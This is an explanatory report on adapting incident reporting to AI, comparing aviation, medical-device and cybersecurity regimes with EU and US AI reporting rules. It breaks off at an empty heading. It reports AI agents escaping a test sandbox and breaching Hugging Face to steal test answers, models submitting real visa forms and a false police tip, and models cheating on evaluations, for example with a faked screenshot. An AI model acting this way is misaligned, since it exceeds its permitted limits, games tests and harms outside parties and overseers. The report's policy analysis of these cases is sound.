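# Adapting Incident Reporting to AI Systems

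## How incident reporting works, and where AI breaks its assumptions

Incident reporting is the practice of collecting accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, to find out why and prevent a repeat. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and computer security teams have done it for decades, some because the law requires it and some by choice. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

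Incident reporting has come late to AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counted only four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. The argument for incident reporting starts from the limits of prevention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, pointed out that even a perfect safety policy would let some serious harms through, and that existing regulators could act on many of them if they knew about them.

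People hope that reporting systems will improve resilience, accountability and trustworthiness. Resilience is the ability to withstand a failure, recover from it and become less likely to repeat it. Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves to be relied on, which can differ considerably from how much people trust it. Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others. For example, a company that quietly fixes every fault it hears about becomes more resilient but no more accountable.

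### The parts of a reporting framework

In a hypothetical case, a nurse in a hospital's emergency department types a patient's symptoms and vital signs into a triage assistant, which proposes an urgency level. A software vendor wrote the assistant, but it relies on another company's language model, which the vendor accesses over the internet. One night the assistant rates a man with chest pain as low urgency. He waits four hours and has a heart attack in the waiting room.

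A working framework needs a trigger, which is a rule for which events to report. Here it might be any serious injury in which the assistant may have played a part. Someone then has to file a report with a particular recipient by a deadline, and someone has to preserve the evidence (the nurse's note, the assistant's answer, and the exact software that produced it) before anyone overwrites it. Investigators work out why the rating was wrong and why nobody caught it. A correction follows, perhaps to the software, the ward's routine, or both. Finally, the lesson has to reach other hospitals with the same assistant and other vendors who use the same model.

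Proposals for AI incident reporting tend to describe the early stages in much more detail than the later ones. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues list what the designer of a reporting system must specify: the events, the information and how to submit it, who reports, by when, who receives the information, and what penalties or protections apply. The list omits preserving evidence and investigating causes. Wei and Heim call reporting only the first step towards learning, and judge the later steps immature in AI, which still lacks agreed methods of investigation.

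### Aviation, medical devices and cybersecurity

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline warned its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

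The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by paying NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. NASA was a good choice because it does not punish pilots. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the procedure. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and send out an alert if they see a hazard. They combine reports of the same event into one record, sometimes telephone the reporter to ask questions, remove identifying details, and destroy the original. The reporter gets back a dated strip as proof of filing. A pilot who inadvertently broke a rule and reported it within ten days can use this proof to avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and anyone with a violation in the previous five years.

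ASRS now receives over 10,000 reports in a typical month and has issued more than 8,150 alerts, but it cannot order anyone to fix a problem. In 2023, for example, it issued an alert about a holding pattern whose direction differed between a pilots' chart and the controllers' chart, and an FAA office arranged the correction. NASA concedes that it is impossible to know how many crashes the system has prevented.

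Accidents follow a separate process. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each appoint a representative. The investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents, and other bodies deal with blame. *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, gives a timetable of a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within 12 months if possible. If the final report is late, investigators must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation.

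Medical devices follow a more legalistic model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million reports a year of suspected device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must all report, and manufacturers have 30 days from learning of an event. The threshold is deliberately low, so nobody has to prove the cause first. The FDA's *Attachment C* covers any device that "may have caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury, as well as malfunctions likely to do so. A hospital must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, so the company best placed to investigate hears about it directly.

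In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database for adverse events across its products and scheduled its device reports to move there in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the duty to report has not changed. But more reports do not guarantee more knowledge. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting elsewhere in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

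Cybersecurity also began with a disaster, when the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted computers at research universities and in the military in 1988. The US Defense Department's research agency then worked with Carnegie Mellon University to set up a coordination centre for such emergencies. The field's most useful practice may be its naming system. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each known software flaw one public identifier, so that a researcher, a software maker and a bank know they mean the same one. The CVE list records flaws, so organisations report actual attacks through other channels. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report significant attacks within 72 hours, although the detailed rule was still pending when Gailmard and colleagues wrote in 2025.

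Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting in cybersecurity changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research in which laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. They also note that, without coordination, 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 cyber reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

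### Five assumptions that AI strains

The designers of incident reporting systems could assume certain things about a product. None of these assumptions holds perfectly even for aircraft. A misheard clearance, for example, can't be examined on a bench like a failed part. But the assumptions hold well enough for aircraft that reporting works, and all of them hold less well for the triage assistant.

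The most basic assumption is that the product has a stable identity. An infusion pump carries a model name and a serial number. The man's chest pain was rated by a model version, meaning one fixed set of trained weights (the numbers a model learned). That version ran inside a configuration, meaning everything around the weights that shapes behaviour, such as the vendor's instructions, filters and settings. The vendor might rewrite the instructions and the model's developer might substitute a new version in the same week, while the name on the nurse's screen stays the same. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues), which draws on years of cataloguing such cases, reports that a long-running incident may involve several model versions and several attempted fixes, each of which adds possible causes for an analyst to sort out.

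Investigators also try to reproduce a failure, for example by putting a suspect valve back on the test rig. But language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same nurse's note might yield "urgent" nine times and "routine" the tenth. This is partly why Wei and Heim (2025), in the longer version of their study, contrast security flaws, which engineers can patch, with AI safety failures, which are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself. A failure can be hard to reproduce in one hospital and still be common worldwide. Paeth and colleagues observe that a small error rate across millions of users can affect thousands of people.

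The cause of an AI system's error is also hard to find by examining the system. A crash investigator may find a cracked bolt, but the assistant's answer came from an enormous number of weights acting together, with no identifiable part responsible for chest pain. Outsiders often cannot access the weights or the configuration. Even the companies involved may not know enough, because their logs may be too thin or someone may have corrupted or destroyed them. Establishing causation also means judging whether the nurse would have rated this man urgent without the assistant, a situation that never happened. Paeth and colleagues conclude that AI reporting has to work despite such uncertainty, as aviation and cybersecurity reporting do. The FDA's "may have caused or contributed" wording shows one way to do this, at least for deciding what triggers a report.

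Incident reporting assumes that an incident has a time and a place, as a plane crash does. If the assistant had rated older women's symptoms one notch too low for seven months, without any dramatic failure, it would be unclear when the incident began or whether it was one incident or four hundred. The AI Incident Database's editors faced this problem with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to wrongful accusations of fraud against families. They could not establish when the faulty components entered the process. They also could not say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Some harms may not show up in any individual. For example, a recommendation system might disproportionately show election-fraud videos to people who already doubt the result.

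Finally, an aircraft has a known maker, whose home country has the right to join the investigation. The triage assistant has a vendor and a separate model developer, and the hospital may have adjusted the settings. Each holds some of the evidence. Complaints tend to go to the seller and no further. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26%, and a government agency 10%. If hospitals behave similarly, the vendor will hear about the chest pain case, but the model's developer, who could check whether other products share the fault, will not.

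Pesticides are probably a better precedent for this last problem than aircraft. Pesticides pass through long distribution chains and can injure people far from the point of sale, so reporting draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, most US states and several international bodies.

### Wei and Heim's framework

Pesticide reporting is one of nine case studies in Wei and Heim's work, which is the most systematic attempt so far to carry lessons from older industries over to AI. The others are nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, all in the United States. The framework describes any reporting system by seven choices. (Its definition of "incident" is wider than the one above, since it includes near misses.)

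| Choice | Options | For the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Repair the assistant, or hold the vendor responsible? |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies and governments, in various pairings | Nurse to vendor, hospital to regulator, or both |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | A missed heart attack, unequal ratings by ethnicity, or a hacked assistant |
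| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | A weakness found in testing, the same weakness live on the ward, a wrong rating that the nurse overrules, or an injured patient |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether silence is an offence |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Whether the vendor learns which nurse complained |
| Action afterwards | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A warning to other hospitals, or a penalty |

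The choices constrain one another, and much depends on who runs the system. Reports that companies must make by law usually go to regulators, because regulators can act on them. Agencies without regulatory powers can more easily win the trust of people who report voluntarily, because these agencies cannot impose fines. Aviation uses both kinds of agency.

Several commentators have suggested copying ASRS for AI, but the model's record in rail is discouraging. NASA runs a close-call system for US railways on the same principles, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim conclude that the ASRS model "has not succeeded elsewhere", which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one failure. NASA lists aviation counterparts in Britain, Canada, Brazil and Japan, although their existence doesn't prove that they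 work.

Still, they have good reasons to doubt that AI would follow the same path as aviation. AI developers compete hard and guard technical information. Labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. AI harms also cross many sectors, so there is no single community to win over, as there was with pilots and controllers. Close relations like those the FAA built with airlines might look like regulatory capture in AI.

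The case studies give stronger support for collecting near misses and for taking reports from many kinds of people. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a system limited to injuries would have excluded most of them. A study of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft estimated that 91% reached the FAA's reporting systems. One central channel supplied most of those reports, but at least ten others contributed. For the triage assistant, this is a reason to collect reports from the nurse who overruled a bad rating as well as from the vendor's lawyers.

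Mandates and voluntary channels then do different jobs. By one estimate, manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because they have to. Few industries compel anyone to report a near miss, and much of the knowledge about near misses sits with people whom no mandate covers. CSET and Gailmard and colleagues both recommend a hybrid for AI, with duties for serious events and an open door for the rest. (Which AI events count as serious in law is a separate and contentious matter.)

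Wei and Heim's best-known finding is that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals require conflicting designs. People who fear a fine, for example, will not volunteer their mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems instead. The reasoning is plausible, and aviation's separate channels fit it. But the claim that dual-purpose systems are rare rests on the earlier literature they cite, and their own case studies neither confirm nor refute it. The appendix to the longer version classifies 28 reporting systems from seven of the nine industries, 15 under learning and 13 under accountability. A footnote explains that the coding treated the two goals as mutually exclusive, so no system could be classified under both. Two FAA employee programmes in the learning group even list regulatory action among the possible consequences of a report.

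### What the public databases can see

Few governments collect reports of AI incidents, so most aggregate knowledge about them comes from public databases. In the most prominent, the AI Incident Database, volunteers and researchers submit news stories, court claims and other public documents, and human editors group them into incidents. It held more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports, when Paeth and colleagues described it, and it has continued to grow. It counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so its totals include near misses and unproven allegations. Since 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run an AI Incidents Monitor, which crawls the web for media reports and classifies them. The OECD calls only events that led to harm "incidents" and uses "hazards" for those that plausibly could.

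These collections are good at showing what kinds of things go wrong, such as car crashes, discriminatory decisions and deepfakes of politicians. Researchers have added classification schemes to the AI Incident Database. One, applied to 214 incidents, separates tangible from intangible harm. Another, applied to 188, records likely technical causes and marks each as known or potential, which avoids overstating what press reports establish. Some entries involve no technical fault, because a deepfake tool can do damage even when it works perfectly.

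These databases contain only incidents that have become public. Their editors usually cannot see a system's weights or configuration, or how many people it affected. Repeated failures are also hard to separate, since several crashes of the same car model may reach a database as one news story about an investigation. Most of the leading contributors come from civil society, and Wei and Heim found little of the industry and government participation that makes the national database of dam failures useful. The databases also do not measure exposure, meaning how much people used each system, so a rising incident count could reflect worse systems, more use or more attention from journalists.

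The case of the man in the waiting room would enter such a database if his family sued or a reporter took an interest. The entry would name the hospital and perhaps the vendor, but would probably leave out the model version. The database would not include the dozens of bad ratings that nurses had overruled in the months before, which are the sort of warning that the crew of TWA 514 never received.

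## Deciding which AI events must be reported

A reporting rule can define its events by the harm that resulted or by what the AI system did. For the triage assistant, a harm-based trigger would be the heart attack in the waiting room. A behaviour-based trigger would be the assistant acting outside its role, whether or not the patient was harmed. For example, it might move a patient down the queue when it was only supposed to propose an urgency level.

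A rule that requires reports of harm produces few trivial reports, and outsiders can usually recognise harm. But the reports arrive after the damage, and someone first has to connect the damage to the AI system. A rule based on the system's behaviour can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. However, applying that rule requires knowing what the system was supposed to do, which often only its operator knows. The rule also misses systems that hurt people while working as designed. Lawmakers in the European Union and three US states have relied mainly on harm, while three US federal agencies chose behaviour for voluntary guidance they issued in October 2026.

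### Two real events and an invented one

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in an isolated environment without internet access, with its usual cyber safety filters turned off. The agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to. They ran on two models, one of which OpenAI had not released. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

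Anthropic disclosed a milder case in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but submitted the real one on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the government.

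The third case is hypothetical. A company sells employers a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Over eighteen months, the tool gradually ranks people over 50 lower, until they get nine interviews per hundred applications while equally qualified younger people get twelve. Among 10,000 older applicants, that is about 300 lost interviews. No applicant can tell that the tool was the reason, and the tool does nothing except rank people.

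### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents, but it has a single definition of the term. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. All four are harms, although a breach of rights can be much less visible than the others.

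The first duty covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes tools for hiring and emergency triage. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the developer (the "provider" in EU terms) must report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the developer establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and at most 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is ten days, and suspecting a causal link is enough. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement" of people's interests under EU law. A developer that needs more time to investigate can send an incomplete report first.

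For deaths, this comes close to the "may have caused or contributed" test for medical devices in the United States. For other harms, the threshold is higher and partly circular. The 15 days start when someone becomes aware of a serious incident, but an event qualifies as one only if the AI system led to the harm. The vendor of the triage assistant might therefore know about the heart attack for weeks before it accepts that the assistant had anything to do with it.

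Article 73 also narrows the duty to report for medical devices, which have their own rules. If the triage assistant were legally a medical device, the AI Act would require reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. The man's heart attack would be reported under the device rules, while a pattern of rating ethnic minority patients as less urgent might have to be reported under the AI Act.

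It is unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the core rules for high-risk systems, including those for deciding which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter and is not named in the postponement, so the reporting duty formally appears to have started in August 2026.

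The duty probably applies to few systems, if any. The same amendment exempts the operators of most high-risk systems that go on the market before the postponed dates, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. That covers every hiring tool now on sale in the EU. The legislators also seem to have regarded Article 73 as one of the postponed rules. For machinery, they grouped it with the high-risk requirements and set a deadline of August 2028 for writing equivalent rules. A court could still read the provisions differently, but a developer could make a strong case that it has nothing to report under Article 73 in December 2026.

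Official guidance has been slow too. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice of 26 September, came with a draft and a reporting template and invited comments until 7 November. The Commission still listed the guidance as a draft in May 2026, and it is unclear whether it has since published a final version.

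The second duty, in Article 55, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the provision on fines applies from a year later. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Developers can sign this voluntary document of July 2025 to help show compliance. It allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms.

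The cybersecurity category matters because the Act's own list of harms does not mention it, and the Hugging Face event was a cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but it may not have been required to, since companies sometimes notify regulators out of caution. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) consider it unclear whether there was a duty to report. The breach caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They note that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but that the guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the event was reportable but that future ones may not be.

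Much of this disagreement seems to be about how far non-binding guidance can extend a list written into law. Without that extension, anyone arguing that the break-in had to be reported would probably need to argue that it seriously harmed property, which is difficult when the financial damage was limited. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry, so it presumably believes some duty applied. Both sides agree that, under the current rules, an agent could do something alarming in Europe without clearly triggering a report.

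### Critical safety incidents in three US states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report any "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena found that the three laws define this term identically. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Two of these occur when a person is injured or dies because somebody stole or tampered with a model's weights, or because the developer lost control of a model. The third is a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

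The remaining kind is based on behaviour and covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or ...". The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to the Hugging Face event and concluded that it was unclear whether the laws covered it. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which may count as deception. But they may just have used every means available, and public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exclusion for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks and did not intend an attack on a real company. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk was the hardest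 to meet, since a breach with no injuries and limited costs is far less severe than 50 deaths.

California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. That is a reasonable reading of the law, though not the only possible one. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control as one route to mass harm, and OpenAI's agents escaped an environment built to contain them. Someone could argue that the escape showed a higher risk even though the damage was small.

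More broadly, a developer must establish whether the model was deceptive and what the event implies for future catastrophes before it knows whether it has to report, and this may take a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so a law should not require a company to have it already.

The deadlines are clearer than the definitions. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours once their laws take effect at the start of 2027.

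| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Apparently in force since August 2026, but probably binding on few systems, if any |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | In force since August 2025 |
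| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or limb | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

Short deadlines don't ensure prompt reports, because they usually run from the moment a company discovers the event. Hoefer describes another Anthropic episode, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew. A 15-day limit from discovery would hardly have shortened the delay, and a company that monitored its models less closely might never have discovered the tip, in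 which case the deadline would never have started.

### The federal guidance on control incidents

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer, reviews the laws that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. But a company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public if there was no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm. A bill before Congress would require reports of dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

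The federal government has instead offered voluntary definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the NSA and CISA. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency with a large role in cybersecurity, and CISA protects civilian networks and infrastructure. Their guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

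Under one definition, a control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. The event can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

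A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, whereas the established definition of a cybersecurity incident is based on its target, a computer system or the information on it. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being instructed to. But a control incident may involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that, without authorisation, operates physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments.

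"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose an agent emails a client's files to a stranger. This could be a control incident if no attacker was involved. But if the agent was following malicious instructions that someone had hidden in a web page (a prompt injection), the guidance treats the action as instructed, so it would not be the primary cause of a control incident. The same goes for a model that someone sabotaged during training.

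It makes sense to distinguish hijacked agents from agents that exceed their limits unprompted, because the former call for better defences against attackers and the latter for changes to training or supervision. Mixing the two would obscure trends in both. But the developer may not know which kind of event occurred until it has studied the logs. A strict separation could also hide weaknesses that both kinds share. For example, the lack of a safeguard that let a hijacked agent email the files would also have let the agent email them unprompted. A sensible reporting form would therefore accept "cause unknown" and allow a correction later.

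The word "significant" leaves more room for disagreement. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list a severity scale among the topics for future work, so two companies could classify the same behaviour differently. The NSA (2026) itself departed from the guidance's definition in a press release four days later, describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a sealed test could be a control incident under the guidance, but arguably not under the press release.

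Notifying the government is the ninth of the ten practices, all of which are voluntary. But according to Hoefer, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said a few days before the guidance appeared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for this. As of November 30, however, Fischer and Presta had found no federal law that clearly required companies to report when their agents break out.

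### The three cases under each definition

| Definition | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Visa applications | Hiring tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident, Article 73 | No, because the agents were not a high-risk system on the EU market | No, for the same reason | Probably, if the rankings breached anti-discrimination law, but the duty is unlikely to bind before December 2027 |
| EU serious incident, Article 55 | Disputed | Probably not, since none of the listed harms is apparent | Only if a powerful general-purpose model underlies the tool and contributed to the discrimination |
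| Critical safety incident, California (New York and Illinois from 2027) | No, according to California officials; unclear, according to Arnold and Llerena | Almost certainly not, with no injury and no sign of catastrophic risk | No |
| Federal control incident | Yes | Very probably | No, because the tool stayed within its task |
| Federal control near miss | No, because it went further and became an incident | No, for the same reason; it would have been one if a safeguard had blocked the submissions at the last moment | No |
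| Harm-based definition of an AI incident | Yes, since an outside company suffered a breach | Doubtful, since the department processed nothing; arguably a near miss | Yes |

No single legal or federal definition clearly covers all three cases. The control-incident definition covers both agent cases but not the hiring tool, which probably hurt the most people. The EU's harm-based definition covers the hiring tool because it includes fundamental rights, but it doesn't clearly cover an agent that broke into a company and did little lasting damage. The state laws don't cover the visa applications or the hiring tool, and probably don't cover the Hugging Face event.

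"Near miss" also means different things in different reporting systems. In a system that defines incidents by harm, the visa case is a near miss at most, because nobody processed the 20 applications. Under the federal definition it is very probably a completed incident, because the model acted outside the limits of its test. If a database combined reports from both kinds of system without recording which definition each report used, its totals would be meaningless.

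The reporting deadline is also a problem for the hiring tool. Article 73 sets a 15-day limit from the day the developer or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, but if rankings shift slowly, there may never be such a day. A legislator could fix this by making a statistical finding a trigger for reporting, such as a difference in interview rates that stays above a set size for three months. The developer would then have a date to count from, provided that somebody measured the difference.

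### Near misses and internal tests

GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Whether to cover internal use is easier to settle than whether to cover near misses. Both real cases above happened in tests, and one affected an outside company before the developer had released one of the models involved. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers are usually the first to use their own most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. They expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as companies use AI to speed up their research. A reporting duty that began only at release would therefore miss some of the riskiest use.

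Voluntary disclosure has not reliably filled this gap. GovAI observes that the public learned about recent events from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

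Whether to require reports of near misses is a harder question. The main argument for collecting them is that serious accidents are rare and often have precursors, as the crash of TWA 514 did. Arnold and Llerena add that when laws cover only mass casualties or enormous losses, governments mostly learn what they would have found out anyway. Hoefer expects a large collection of reports to show which controls keep failing and which safeguards catch the failures. It might also show which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. This would be especially valuable for AI because nobody yet knows how well misbehaviour in a test predicts harm outside it.

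The evidence that near-miss reporting works comes from aviation and medicine, where near misses and accidents often share a cause. The same may be true of AI agents, but no reporting system has yet collected enough cases to show it.

The most practical objection to a broad definition is the number of reports it would produce. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to Arnold and Llerena. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. Whether that counts as a control near miss depends on how one reads "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable". Suppose a developer runs 50,000 test sessions a week and the model tries to get around a restriction in 1% of them. A broad definition would produce 500 reports a week from that one company, most of them nearly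 identical. NASA's aviation system receives more reports than that, but it serves a whole country and has analysts to screen every one.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a poor one or none at all. Voluntary disclosure has a similar drawback, since companies that disclose attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Hoefer notes that a full account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another safety team.

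These objections apply much more strongly to requiring a prompt, detailed report of every near miss than to lighter forms of reporting. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping rapid reports for the most severe events and allowing periodic reports for many others, with companies permitted to combine and anonymise cases. If an urgent report would interfere with containing the problem, the company could send a brief notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to adjust the categories over time, so that companies can stop reporting a type of event once it is well understood.

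A workable rule might be to require prompt notice whenever an agent's uninstructed action reaches a person or system outside the developer, whatever the damage. That would cover both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications, and no one would first have to decide whether the model was deceptive or how much catastrophic risk it posed. Companies would also find it hard to defend keeping these events quiet, since someone outside the company has already been affected. Near misses that stayed inside the company could go into a quarterly summary giving the number of each type, the number of test sessions and a few cases in detail. The summary would need the number of sessions because otherwise the company that tests most would look the most dangerous.

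This arrangement would still not help the older warehouse applicants. Proposals to widen reporting in response to the events of 2026 focus on frontier developers and on agents that exceed their limits. The hiring tool's vendor may not be a frontier developer, and the tool did not exceed its limits. Those applicants depend on the postponed European rules, ordinary discrimination law, and someone comparing interview rates by age.

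## Recording which version failed and what it did

Comparing interview rates by age could show that the hiring tool treats older applicants worse. To explain the gap, or to warn other employers, someone would also need to know which system ranked the applicants in each of the eighteen months. As with the triage assistant, the product's name isn't enough to identify the system.

### What a product name leaves out

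The weights are the easiest part of an AI system to identify, since developers usually give each model version its own name, often with a date. Many also offer an undated name that always points to the newest version. If the triage assistant's vendor logs only the undated name, the log won't show which weights the assistant used when it rated the man with chest pain.

The configuration has more parts, and each can change a rating while the weights stay the same. The vendor's instructions, which the software places before every nurse's note, might include a line telling the model to choose the higher urgency when in doubt. Deleting that line could lower many ratings. The assistant may have tools, such as a lookup in the patient's record, and may rate differently when the lookup fails. It may add retrieved data, such as passages from the hospital's chest pain guideline, to the model's input.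 Some products also keep a memory of earlier sessions. Safety filters, often separate programs, can block or replace an answer before the nurse sees it.

Sampling settings control how much randomness goes into the text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature (T) changes these probabilities by raising each to the power of 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives "urgent" 80% and "routine" 20%. At a temperature of 1, 20% of answers will be "routine". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that to about 6%. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 would more than triple the number of patients like this one who get the wrong rating.

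The remaining parts are the hardware and the serving software, which distributes requests among servers and runs the model's calculations. Customers rarely see either and might reasonably expect neither to affect the answers.

### Anthropic's three faults

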